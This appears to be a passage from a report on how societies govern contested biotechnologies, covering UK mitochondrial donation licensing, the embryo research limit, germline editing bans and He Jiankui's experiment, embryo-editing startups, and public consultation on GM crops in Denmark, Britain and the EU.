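The best illustration of British licensing is a treatment that the original Act did not allow. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, carry a few dozen genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart disease and early death. Doctors can often test IVF embryos and choose one with few faulty copies, but this does not work when nearly all of the mother's copies are faulty.

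Pronuclear transfer offers these women another option. An embryologist fertilises one egg from the mother and one from a donor. Before the DNA from the egg and sperm merges, it sits in two packets called pronuclei. The embryologist removes the donor egg's pronuclei and replaces them with those from the mother's egg. The child inherits nearly all its genes from its parents but most of its mitochondria from the donor. A daughter would pass those mitochondria on, so the change is heritable, although the procedure edits no genes.

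When Parliament amended the Act in 2008, it kept the ban on placing altered embryos in a woman but allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, if both Houses agreed. Researchers in Newcastle showed in 2010 that pronuclear transfer was possible in human embryos. The government then asked the HFEA for a scientific review, and a panel of experts reported in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. The panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for more experiments. One concern was that some of the mother's mitochondria travel with her pronuclei and might multiply. The Newcastle team reduced this carry-over to below 2% in most embryos, but the proportion later rose in one line of stem cells grown from an embryo with 4%.

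The public consultation ran from September to December 2012. Groups of about 30 people in Newcastle, Cardiff and London each met twice to hear evidence and discuss it. Interviewers surveyed nearly 1,000 people face to face, and more than 1,800 people answered an online questionnaire. The HFEA also held two open meetings and a discussion with six people affected by mitochondrial disease.

People in the workshops and the survey mostly favoured the technique, provided that it was safe enough and regulated. Most of those who gave a view in the open questionnaire opposed it. In March 2013 the HFEA told ministers that there was general support, and critics accused it of discounting the answers it disliked. But the survey was a better guide to public opinion than the questionnaire, because people choose whether to fill in an open questionnaire and those with strong objections have the most reason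 to. The workshops showed what people thought after hearing more, though the organisers chose the information.

On 3 February 2015 MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords followed three weeks later by 280 to 48. The HFEA waited for the fourth scientific review, then agreed in December 2016 to accept applications. It licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017, but each patient needs separate approval, and it had approved the first two by early 2018.

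*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided, but doctors had already done much of the selection. They had received 196 referrals and offered embryo testing to 36 women. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reported that 8 of the 22 patients who began the transfer procedure became pregnant. Eight children had been born, including identical twins, and one pregnancy was continuing.

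All eight children were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up between 5% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood, which is below the level that causes disease. One child later developed an abnormal heart rhythm and high blood fats, and both responded to treatment. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away by itself. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure had contributed to either child's problems, since IVF and the mothers' illnesses also carry risks.

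Eight children are too few to establish safety. If the true risk of mitochondrial disease were nearly one in three, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the eight would ever develop it. The paper reports developmental assessments at 18 months for only two children, both normal. The 2026 review *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* still reports eight births, and lists Australia as the only other country that has legally regulated the technique.

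The clinic received its licence seven years after the Newcastle demonstration. Deliberation caused only some of that delay, because scientists needed part of the time for safety experiments. Deliberation also determined the conditions of the treatment's use. Treatment was limited to one licensed clinic and to cases of serious disease, each patient needed a separate decision, and the clinic had to offer long-term follow-up for the children.

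### The proposal to extend the limit to 30 days

The 14-day limit is still British law. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). This prompted an 18-month review by an independent ethics body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), which recommended a maximum of 30 days on 8 December 2026. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the regulator would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

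The extra two weeks would let scientists watch organs begin to form and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. Many birth defects arise in this period. After about day 28, researchers can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. The review included discussions with 110 members of the public. According to a Chinese news report on the review, *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), the options ranged from banning embryo research to removing the legal limit, and a limit of 56 days had less public support.

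Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, since scientists asked to move it once it began to restrict them. This worry is serious and applies to the next limit too, because scientists could make the same argument on day 30. But the rule has held for ten years since the 2016 experiments, and its supporters are asking Parliament to change it openly. Cavaliere's defence of the original compromise allows the number to change, as long as the people who accepted it get a say in any new one.

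They may have to wait. Six months before the Nuffield Council reported, the government said in the Lords debate that it had no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session. It was considering its options but gave no date.

### Who did the research, and what they did

British licences kept mitochondrial donation out of clinics until Parliament had voted, and then imposed conditions that private clinics could not avoid. Rules attached to public money would miss most fertility treatment in Britain, because patients now pay privately for 73% of it, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026). The Act covers these patients as fully as it covers NHS patients.

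American funding bans mainly changed who did the research, and where. They slowed some basic biology and the creation of new stem-cell lines, but private clinics, states and foreign laboratories took up much of the rest. In 1997, Cook-Deegan mentioned a reported pregnancy using a form of mitochondrial donation, apparently at a private institution, but could not say in which country. In late 2015, Congress used another budget clause to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering such treatments. In April 2016, a boy was born after a New York doctor carried out the procedure in Mexico. The clause kept the treatment out of American clinics because it blocked a permission that doctors needed, not just a grant, but it produced nothing like the follow-up in Newcastle.

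People can also get around licensing rules by going abroad. Cook-Deegan describes a British widow who could not use her husband's frozen sperm because he had never consented in writing, so she took it to another European country for treatment. Scientists sometimes respect a limit that no national law imposes, as the American team did when it stopped its embryo experiment in 2016.

The United States could not easily have copied Britain's licensing system. Congress would have had to vote to allow some embryo research, which opponents of abortion could not accept. A funding ban was easier to pass because it let opponents condemn the research while supporters continued it with private money.

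## Expert statements and national bans on editing human embryos

American and British lawmakers disagreed about research on embryos, but both stopped doctors from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants inherit the change. Somatic editing changes the DNA of other cells and affects only the patient. Researchers now do both with CRISPR, a tool that spread through laboratories worldwide from 2012 with hardly any public consultation.

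### A tool nobody had to approve

CRISPR editing uses a short piece of RNA, the guide, to find a matching stretch of about 20 DNA letters. A protein, usually Cas9, then cuts both strands of the DNA there, and the cell repairs the break. If the cell just rejoins the ends, it often adds or loses a few letters, which can switch the gene off. If researchers supply a template, the cell may copy it into the gene.

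David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced a gentler method, base editing, in 2016. *A hit for base editing* explains that a modified Cas9 carries an enzyme that chemically converts one DNA letter, for example turning an A into a molecule the cell reads as a G. The Cas9 nicks only the opposite strand, which prompts the cell to rewrite that strand to match.

Older editing methods needed a new protein for every target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new guide RNA, which a laboratory can order cheaply. CRISPR quickly became a standard way to study genes (New York Times, 2026). American universities already had committees to enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines, which also covered CRISPR, so nobody had to make a new decision about it.

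The public argument was mostly about inheritance. Somatic treatments went to drug regulators, who already had procedures for testing them on consenting patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 27-year-old man who died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his experimental therapy. Harm from somatic treatments is unlikely to pass to the patient's children. Crop regulators argued over whether an edited plant counted as genetically modified. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declined to regulate edited plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, while the European Union's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the existing rules for modified ones.

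A person who grows from an edited embryo never agreed to the experiment and may pass its mistakes on to their children. Ethicists had distinguished heritable (germline) changes from non-heritable (somatic) ones since the early 1980s, so the rules for editing embryos, CRISPR's most controversial use, were partly in place before CRISPR was invented.

### Restraints before the first birth

In the mid-1980s the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for germline changes. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, asked for an outright ban in 1985, but the committee deliberately kept its wording. Cook-Deegan admired the phrase because it ruled out germline proposals at the time but left the committee free to consider a good enough one later.

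Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made germline alteration a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and only parliament can make an exception. Cook-Deegan thought such laws risky because legislators cannot foresee every technique. His example was mitochondrial donation, which the German law very likely made a crime even though it involves no gene splicing.

Neither rule constrained anyone much until CRISPR made precise embryo editing possible. In January 2015 a small group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore held a meeting in Napa, California, modeled on Asilomar, and afterwards urged scientists to hold off on clinical use. That spring a Chinese team reported editing embryos that could never have developed into babies. The experiment caused an international uproar and more calls for a moratorium, according to MPR News' *Breaking taboo, Swedish scientist seeks to edit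 DNA of healthy human embryos* (2016).

The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington in December 2015, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers supported laboratory research but declared that clinical germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not specify how to recognise a consensus or whose consensus would count.

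In the same month, Congress added the budget clause that also blocked mitochondrial donation in American clinics. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for a trial involving an embryo with a heritable genetic change. A company can normally begin a trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but under the clause the agency treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Congress has to renew the clause every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Jewish World Review notes that privately funded editing in the laboratory remains legal.

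Patent owners have also set limits. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, licenses CRISPR and base editing to companies. A spokeswoman told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification". When the institute licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for crops in 2016, it ruled out sterile seeds and gene drives, which push a gene through a wild population. A patent owner can set or drop such terms without a vote in any parliament. The institute's earliest CRISPR patents will expire in the early 2030s.

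| Restraint | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH committee's refusal, 1980s | Institutions that take NIH money | Private clinics and other countries |
| German criminal law, 1990 | Everyone in Germany | Treatment abroad |
| Summit statement, 2015 | Nobody, legally | Anything a scientist will defy colleagues to do |
| American budget clause, 2015 | Anyone who needs FDA permission for a trial | Laboratory work and trials abroad |
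| Broad Institute licences | Companies that license its patents | Internal research at non-profit institutions |

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack 32 letters of this gene and resist infection. His team injected CRISPR into embryos, tested a few cells from each and transferred some of the embryos to the women. Twin girls, whom He called Lulu and Nana, were born in autumn 2018, and a third child was later born to another couple.

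The girls did not need the edit to be born without HIV, because clinics can wash sperm to keep a father from passing on the virus. The edit also failed to give either twin the natural 32-letter deletion. One had different changes in both copies of the gene, and nobody had tested their effects. The other kept an unaltered copy, so she could presumably still catch HIV. The data also showed signs of mosaicism, meaning some cells carried an edit and others did not.

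Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui presented an ethics approval from a private hospital, but the hospital denied giving it, and a court later found that his team had forged the review documents. He told the couples in the consent form that they were joining an AIDS vaccine project. He entered the trial in China's public registry only after the twins were born.

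Several American scientists knew something about the plan. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected, but did not make the pregnancy public. Stanford University investigated three faculty members who had been in contact with He, cleared them of taking part, and found that they had raised serious concerns with him. No international body existed to receive such reports, though the scientists could have gone to He's university or to a journalist. Antonio Regalado, a journalist, exposed the trial in November 2018, just before He was due to speak at the second international summit, in Hong Kong.

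In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. He said in January 2026 that the children were healthy, but The New York Times notes that nobody has independently assessed them.

These restraints did not stop He Jiankui. The German law and the American budget clause did not apply in Shenzhen, and the restraints that did apply there depended on He being honest or on somebody reporting him. He Jiankui had also found encouragement in a 2017 report by the American academies, which concluded that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions. His application for ethics approval cited the report.

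The punishment may have deterred others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos and use them to start pregnancies, at first to protect the children against HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021.

### Calls for a moratorium

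The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment but said it was time to define a path towards proper trials. This alarmed some of the field's founders. In March 2019, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave about two years' notice, justified its decision in public and established that its citizens broadly agreed. Governments never adopted the plan as a treaty.

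In 2020, an international commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society considered what a first trial would require. It proposed limiting early use to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child by other means. Under the proposal, doctors could replace a harmful variant only with one already common in the population. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could show, before pregnancy, that every cell of an embryo had the right edit.

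In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a registry of gene-editing trials and a confidential way to report suspect research. The scientists who knew of He's plans had no such way to report them. The WHO has no power to enforce either recommendation. In 2023 the organisers of the third summit, in London, again said nobody had shown that germline editing was safe. They also considered the public debate unfinished, so more than seven years after the Washington summit, neither condition had been met.

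In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a longer moratorium, of ten years. Foong's *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* summarises their argument that couples already have safer options, such as embryo testing and donated eggs or sperm. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, the three groups later asked regulators, funders and journals to deny recognition to anyone who ignores the rules. They also want safety data from several generations of monkeys first. Collecting those data would realistically take at least ten years, because rhesus macaques take about four years to reach breeding age.

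These groups have a commercial interest as well as an ethical one, because their members develop somatic treatments. They warned that a scandal over edited babies could destroy trust in those treatments too. Their commercial interest does not make the safety argument wrong, and scientists without the same stake have reached similar conclusions. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler supports a temporary moratorium on heritable editing but opposes a ban on editing embryos in the laboratory.

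### The companies

Three American companies that planned to edit embryos for pregnancies came to public attention in 2025. The oldest, Bootstrap Bio, was about 18 months old in June, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). It planned to start human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might escape American rules. It ran short of money and closed in late 2025.

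The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, at first named the Manhattan Project. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company lasted only months, stopping work at the end of 2025 after its founders fell out. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group that campaigns against heritable editing, reports that her co-founder blamed a separate entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands.

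The third company, Preventive, is still operating. Lucas Harrington, one of its founders, argues that editing a sick adult usually cannot undo the damage. He estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. According to Business Standard (2025), it promises to publish its findings and not to run clinical trials until the method is proven safe.

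Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. It has promised to operate only in the United States and to obey federal and state rules. But Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which aim to give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibitions. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that in September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

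### The Columbia experiments

The best recent evidence on those risks comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. In 2020 Egli's team used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. Repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome that carried the gene. On 1 June 2026 the team posted the preprint *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

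The researchers edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. In 13 embryos injected with the editor as a protein, 61% of the cells they examined had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one and 16% in neither. They found no large deletions. When they injected RNA instructions for making the editor instead, none of 19 embryos developed beyond the first few cell divisions. The guide for the haemoglobin genes led the editor to unintended sites, and it altered one of them in about 37% of the DNA sequences they read.

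Seven of the nine embryos that researchers could check for mosaicism were mosaic, partly because the injection came after the one-cell embryo had copied its chromosomes, when it held four copies of the gene to edit. If an editor had an independent 80% chance of changing each copy, it would change all four in only 41% of embryos. A clinic would struggle to detect the failures, because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If one cell in ten was unedited and the cells were well mixed, a sample of five would miss the problem 59% of the time. The sample also comes from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, and not from the cells that become the fetus. Jerabek and colleagues think that editing 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the embryo copies its chromosomes, could prevent mosaicism.

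The version that *Nature* published on 9 September no longer has the phrase "without chromosomal alterations" in its title. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that large deletions occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. Egli said that safe clinical use is not currently possible and hoped the results would discourage anyone from trying it.

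The biochemist Alexis Komor told Scientific American (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*) that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. Any such agreement did not extend to China, where researchers have base-edited embryos in the laboratory since 2017. Egli's university reviewed the ethics of the work, although no law required it to.

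The ban on embryo research made federal funding unavailable, so Nucleus Genomics, a company that hopes to sell embryo editing, will pay for the next stage of research on whether it is safe. Nucleus screens IVF embryos and has advertised with the slogan "have your best baby" on the New York subway.

### How few couples have no alternative

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, and the chance that all of five embryos are affected is about one in a thousand. Testing is useless only when every embryo must inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies.

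Couples who are certain to pass on a genetic disease are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing might benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year. By comparison, American IVF produced about 96,000 births in 2023. The 2020 commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Many of those couples may live far from any clinic that could edit an embryo.

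Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples and then help those who produce few embryos. If a couple has only two embryos and one parent carries a single faulty copy of a gene that causes a dominant disease, both embryos will be affected a quarter of the time. The need is real, but current methods do not suit it because researchers have to edit embryos before they can test them. They would therefore edit every embryo, including the healthy ones. If both parents are carriers of a recessive disease, three embryos in four would face the risk of editing for no benefit.

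Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, sees no reason to take that risk when screening works. In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics objected more fundamentally to the claim that editing prevents disease. An embryo in a dish is a possible person, and no sick child exists unless somebody chooses to transfer it. On this view, editing is more like a fertility treatment, because it helps parents have a genetically related child. That weakens the comparison with treating a sick patient, though medicine often helps people who want such a child.

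Low medical demand also gives companies a reason to look for a bigger market in enhancement. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that using germline modification to prevent disease offered no real benefit and that the technology was only for enhancement. Bootstrap Bio asked on its website, "why should only the smart have access to smart genes?" Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's legacy, fears that many parents would edit their children's genes reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racism feeling obliged to change a child's skin colour.

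Enhancement is much harder than such plans imply. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait like intelligence, and Egli guesses that scientists could combine perhaps three to five edits in one embryo.

### Ethics, mosaicism and demand

Mosaicism and other safety problems would probably have kept most clinics away from germline editing even without a ban, since a clinic that produced a sick child this way would face ruin. But these problems did not stop He Jiankui, who went ahead after his own tests found an unedited copy of the gene in one twin. Safety problems deter only people who think that exposing a child to them is wrong or too risky for themselves, so some of the restraint that seems to be technical is ethical.

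Low demand helps explain why the bans met so little resistance. British patients' groups campaigned for years to keep embryo research legal, but embryo testing already serves nearly everyone who might campaign for embryo editing. Low demand does not fully explain why only three edited children are known, all from one laboratory, because CRISPR is cheap and He Jiankui found volunteers who had no medical need for the edit.

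The effect of deliberation is easiest to see in people who were willing to go ahead. Rebrikov met official disapproval, and the American companies considered moving abroad or finding a way around the FDA. Hurlbut says the budget clause has "held a line" while the debate continues. On the scale of effect, germline editing in patients counts as delayed, apart from one known breach. Safety concerns alone might have produced most of that delay so far. The bans will matter more if somebody solves mosaicism, because they will then forbid something respectable doctors want to offer.

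### The consensus nobody measured

The 2015 summit made societal consensus a condition, but no official body appears ever to have measured that consensus or decided how much agreement would be enough. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) still calls for a moratorium until society reaches consensus.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for deliberation. In 2020 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 20 countries in which majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth. In 16 of those countries, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People who hold both views have not settled on a policy. DNA Dialogues, a Dutch project, reviewed a decade of public engagement studies in 2024 and found that participants were mostly white and highly educated. The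 researchers who ran the studies had often asked which uses people approved of without asking why, or what they counted as a serious disease.

As long as the condition has no agreed measure, opponents can always say that society is not ready, and supporters can pick a favourable poll. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, posted Pew results in June 2025 when he announced he wanted to invest in embryo editing, and months later he put money into Preventive.

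## Public consultation and consumer refusal of genetically modified crops

Denmark had a way to find out what citizens could agree on long before the 2015 gene-editing summit called for a broad consensus. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, brought small groups of citizens together to question experts and write recommendations. Researchers call these groups mini-publics, and the first Danish one considered gene technology. In 2003 Britain held a far larger debate about whether its farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Both exercises produced only advice, but many supermarkets, grain buyers and governments used their power to refuse the crops outright.

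Scientists make a GM crop by inserting DNA, often from another species, into a plant. Most GM crops on the market survive a weedkiller that would otherwise harm them, make a protein that kills certain insects, or do both. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996.

### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Board scheduled each conference several months before parliament had to deal with the issue, according to *Consensus Conferences*. It chose the panel from volunteers and tried to get a mix of ages, occupations and education, so selection was not purely by lot, although Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, describes the members as citizens selected by lot. Each panel had 12 to 16 members, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method. A group that small cannot represent a country statistically. Even with a true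 lottery, a view held by one Dane in ten would be missing from nearly a quarter of panels of 14.

The members spend two weekends studying the subject and deciding what to ask experts. They then question the experts at a public conference and write a report, seeking wording they can all accept. On the last day they present it to the experts, the press and the audience. According to the Board's own account, on the Co-Intelligence Institute's website, the experts may correct factual errors at this point but have no influence on the panel's opinions. The report goes next to members of parliament, who do not have to reply. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was in a stronger position because the council that had asked for its advice could turn it into local law.

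After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament decided not to fund the genetic engineering of animals under a research programme. This was a substantive decision, and its timing suggests that the panel had some influence. But Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, reports that a heated public debate in the mid-1980s had already led to a 1986 law that virtually banned the release of modified organisms. The law does not fully explain the funding decision, because releasing organisms and funding animal research are separate matters, but it does show that Danish politicians were wary of the technology before the panel met. Parliament relaxed the ban in 1991 in response to a European directive.

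Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament about the conferences. He concluded that public participation can help existing institutions but does not replace them. The Danish Board of Technology held more than 20 conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

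Britain tried this method of public consultation on plant biotechnology in 1994. Times Higher Education reported that sixteen lay people met over two weekends, agreed on seven questions and debated them with experts for three days. The Science Museum and a research council organised the event, but neither decided whether farmers could grow GM crops.

### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored the next public consultation, GM Nation?, and promised to respond to it. Its official aim, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to inform decision-making with the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level". A science review and an economic study ran alongside the consultation.

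In late 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, mostly with members of the public, to find out how people framed the issue. They used the results to design the main debate, which ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It included about 675 public meetings, from large regional events to discussions in village halls, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires.

Anybody could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so the results were open to the same self-selection bias as the later online questionnaire on mitochondrial donation. To check the results, the organisers recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks reading about GM crops, and met again. Independent evaluators later added a survey, which Ipsos' *GM Food* describes as 1,363 face-to-face interviews with a representative sample.

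| Evidence | Who took part | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questionnaires | About 37,000 people who chose to reply | More than half never wanted GM crops grown in Britain |
| Recruited groups | 77 people with no previous involvement | Less hostile at first; more worried about risks after two weeks, but readier to accept some benefits |
| Survey | 1,363 people | Just over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and many did neither |

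The organisers of the debate reported that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, saw little reason to grow them soon, distrusted both the government and the companies, and became more opposed as they learned more. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), evaluators who studied the debate for twelve months with behind-the-scenes access concluded that it had exaggerated anti-GM feeling. The survey supports the evaluators' conclusion, but opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one, which supports the organisers' finding that few people wanted the crops soon.

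The public seems to have liked being consulted. Slides from one of the evaluators, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2004), report that 77% of those surveyed thought such debates would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. The Open University's teaching material on the debate describes the timetable as rushed and too late. The organisers had to finish before the results of the government's field trials came out that October.

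Those trials probably explain the government's decision better than the debate does, because the decision followed a distinction between crops that appeared in the trial results but not in the debate. Researchers had split fields in half, planted a GM crop on one side and a conventional one on the other, and counted the wildlife. The weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and insects than those used with the conventional crops, while those used with GM maize left more. In March 2004 ministers said they saw no scientific case for a blanket ban. They opposed growing the beet and the rape as the trials had managed them, and agreed to the maize under conditions.

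The debate may have influenced the conditions, which included plans to protect farmers from GM contamination and compensate those affected. Three weeks later Bayer, the maize's owner, abandoned plans to sell it in Britain, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The public therefore got the outcome most questionnaire respondents had wanted, although the government had decided otherwise. The trials were also partly a result of earlier public argument, because the industry had agreed in the late 1990s to delay commercial planting until they were finished.

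### How often governments follow a panel's advice

Two well-known cases cannot show how much influence mini-publics usually have. Mehr Demokratie's *Impacts of citizens' assemblies* reports that more than 700 have met since 2004, and some recent ones have discussed AI. Studies of their effects are hard to combine because they measure different things. In a systematic review, *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) found three measures: whether later decisions matched the recommendations, whether policymakers considered the recommendations, and whether the way government works had changed.

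The best figures on whether authorities follow the public's recommendations come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Chwalisz, who assessed deliberative processes for the OECD, judged them by four standards, one of which was evidence of impact on public decisions. By 2020 the OECD had collected 289 cases, but it knew what had happened to the recommendations in only 55. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those 55 cases, and none in six of them.

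The missing cases could change this figure a lot, because governments have more reason to report on panels whose advice they took. If authorities adopted most of the advice in only 30% of the 234 missing cases, the overall figure would fall from about 76% to 39%. *The impact of deliberative mini-publics*, a later LSE review of 121 articles on climate and energy panels, still found gaps, including in research on whether the panels changed how people think.

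Even complete figures would be weak evidence of influence, because governments choose which panels to commission. A minister may want public backing for an existing plan, or may ask only about matters on which any answer would be acceptable. Suppose a government carries out seven of a panel's ten recommendations but had already planned to do six of those seven. The adoption rate is 70%, but the panel changed only one decision. Joan Font and colleagues tracked proposals from local consultations in Spain and found that councils were more likely to adopt the cheap ones and those that did not challenge existing policy. One would expect this pattern if much of the apparent influence is selection.

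A low adoption rate can also understate a panel's influence, because the panel may persuade officials to drop a plan before they announce it, or give opposition politicians an argument they use years later. Better evidence would come from cases where a government followed recommendations that went against its stated plans. The Danish funding decision comes fairly close, but nobody has counted enough such cases to give a rate.

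### Supermarkets and the European halt

European shoppers bought GM food before they began to refuse it. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and priced it below ordinary purée, and customers bought about 1.8 million tins. Sales fell as the controversy grew, and the product disappeared from shelves in 1999.

By then retailers were competing to be free of GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland removed them from its own products in 1998. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco followed the next year, as did large manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé in Britain. A supermarket could make this choice without deciding whether GM food was dangerous, because GM soya offered no benefit that shoppers could notice and using it risked losing customers to a rival. Campaigners therefore only had to persuade a minority of shoppers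 to care strongly about the issue.

Labels helped European consumers refuse GM crops, but they mostly did so only in food that had to be labelled. European law requires a label on food with GM ingredients, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, finds that most food manufacturers in Spain have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label. Spain nevertheless imports large quantities of GM soya and maize for its livestock.

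Governments acted at about the same time. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules that year and approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

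The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the general halt had caused undue delay and that national bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. The ruling came too late to end the halt, and it did not persuade European farmers to grow the crops or shops to sell them. The complaint may have led the EU to end the halt sooner, but the five governments had also obtained the rules they had asked for.

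Cultivation changed little after the halt on approvals ended. France grew about 22,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in 2007, then banned it in 2008. This is good evidence that refusal, not just farmers' lack of interest, kept the crop out. In 2013 Monsanto, the American company that led the market, said it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in the EU. ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) quotes the company describing the EU as "effectively a conventional seed market". Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and most have done so.

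### Wheat and sterile seeds

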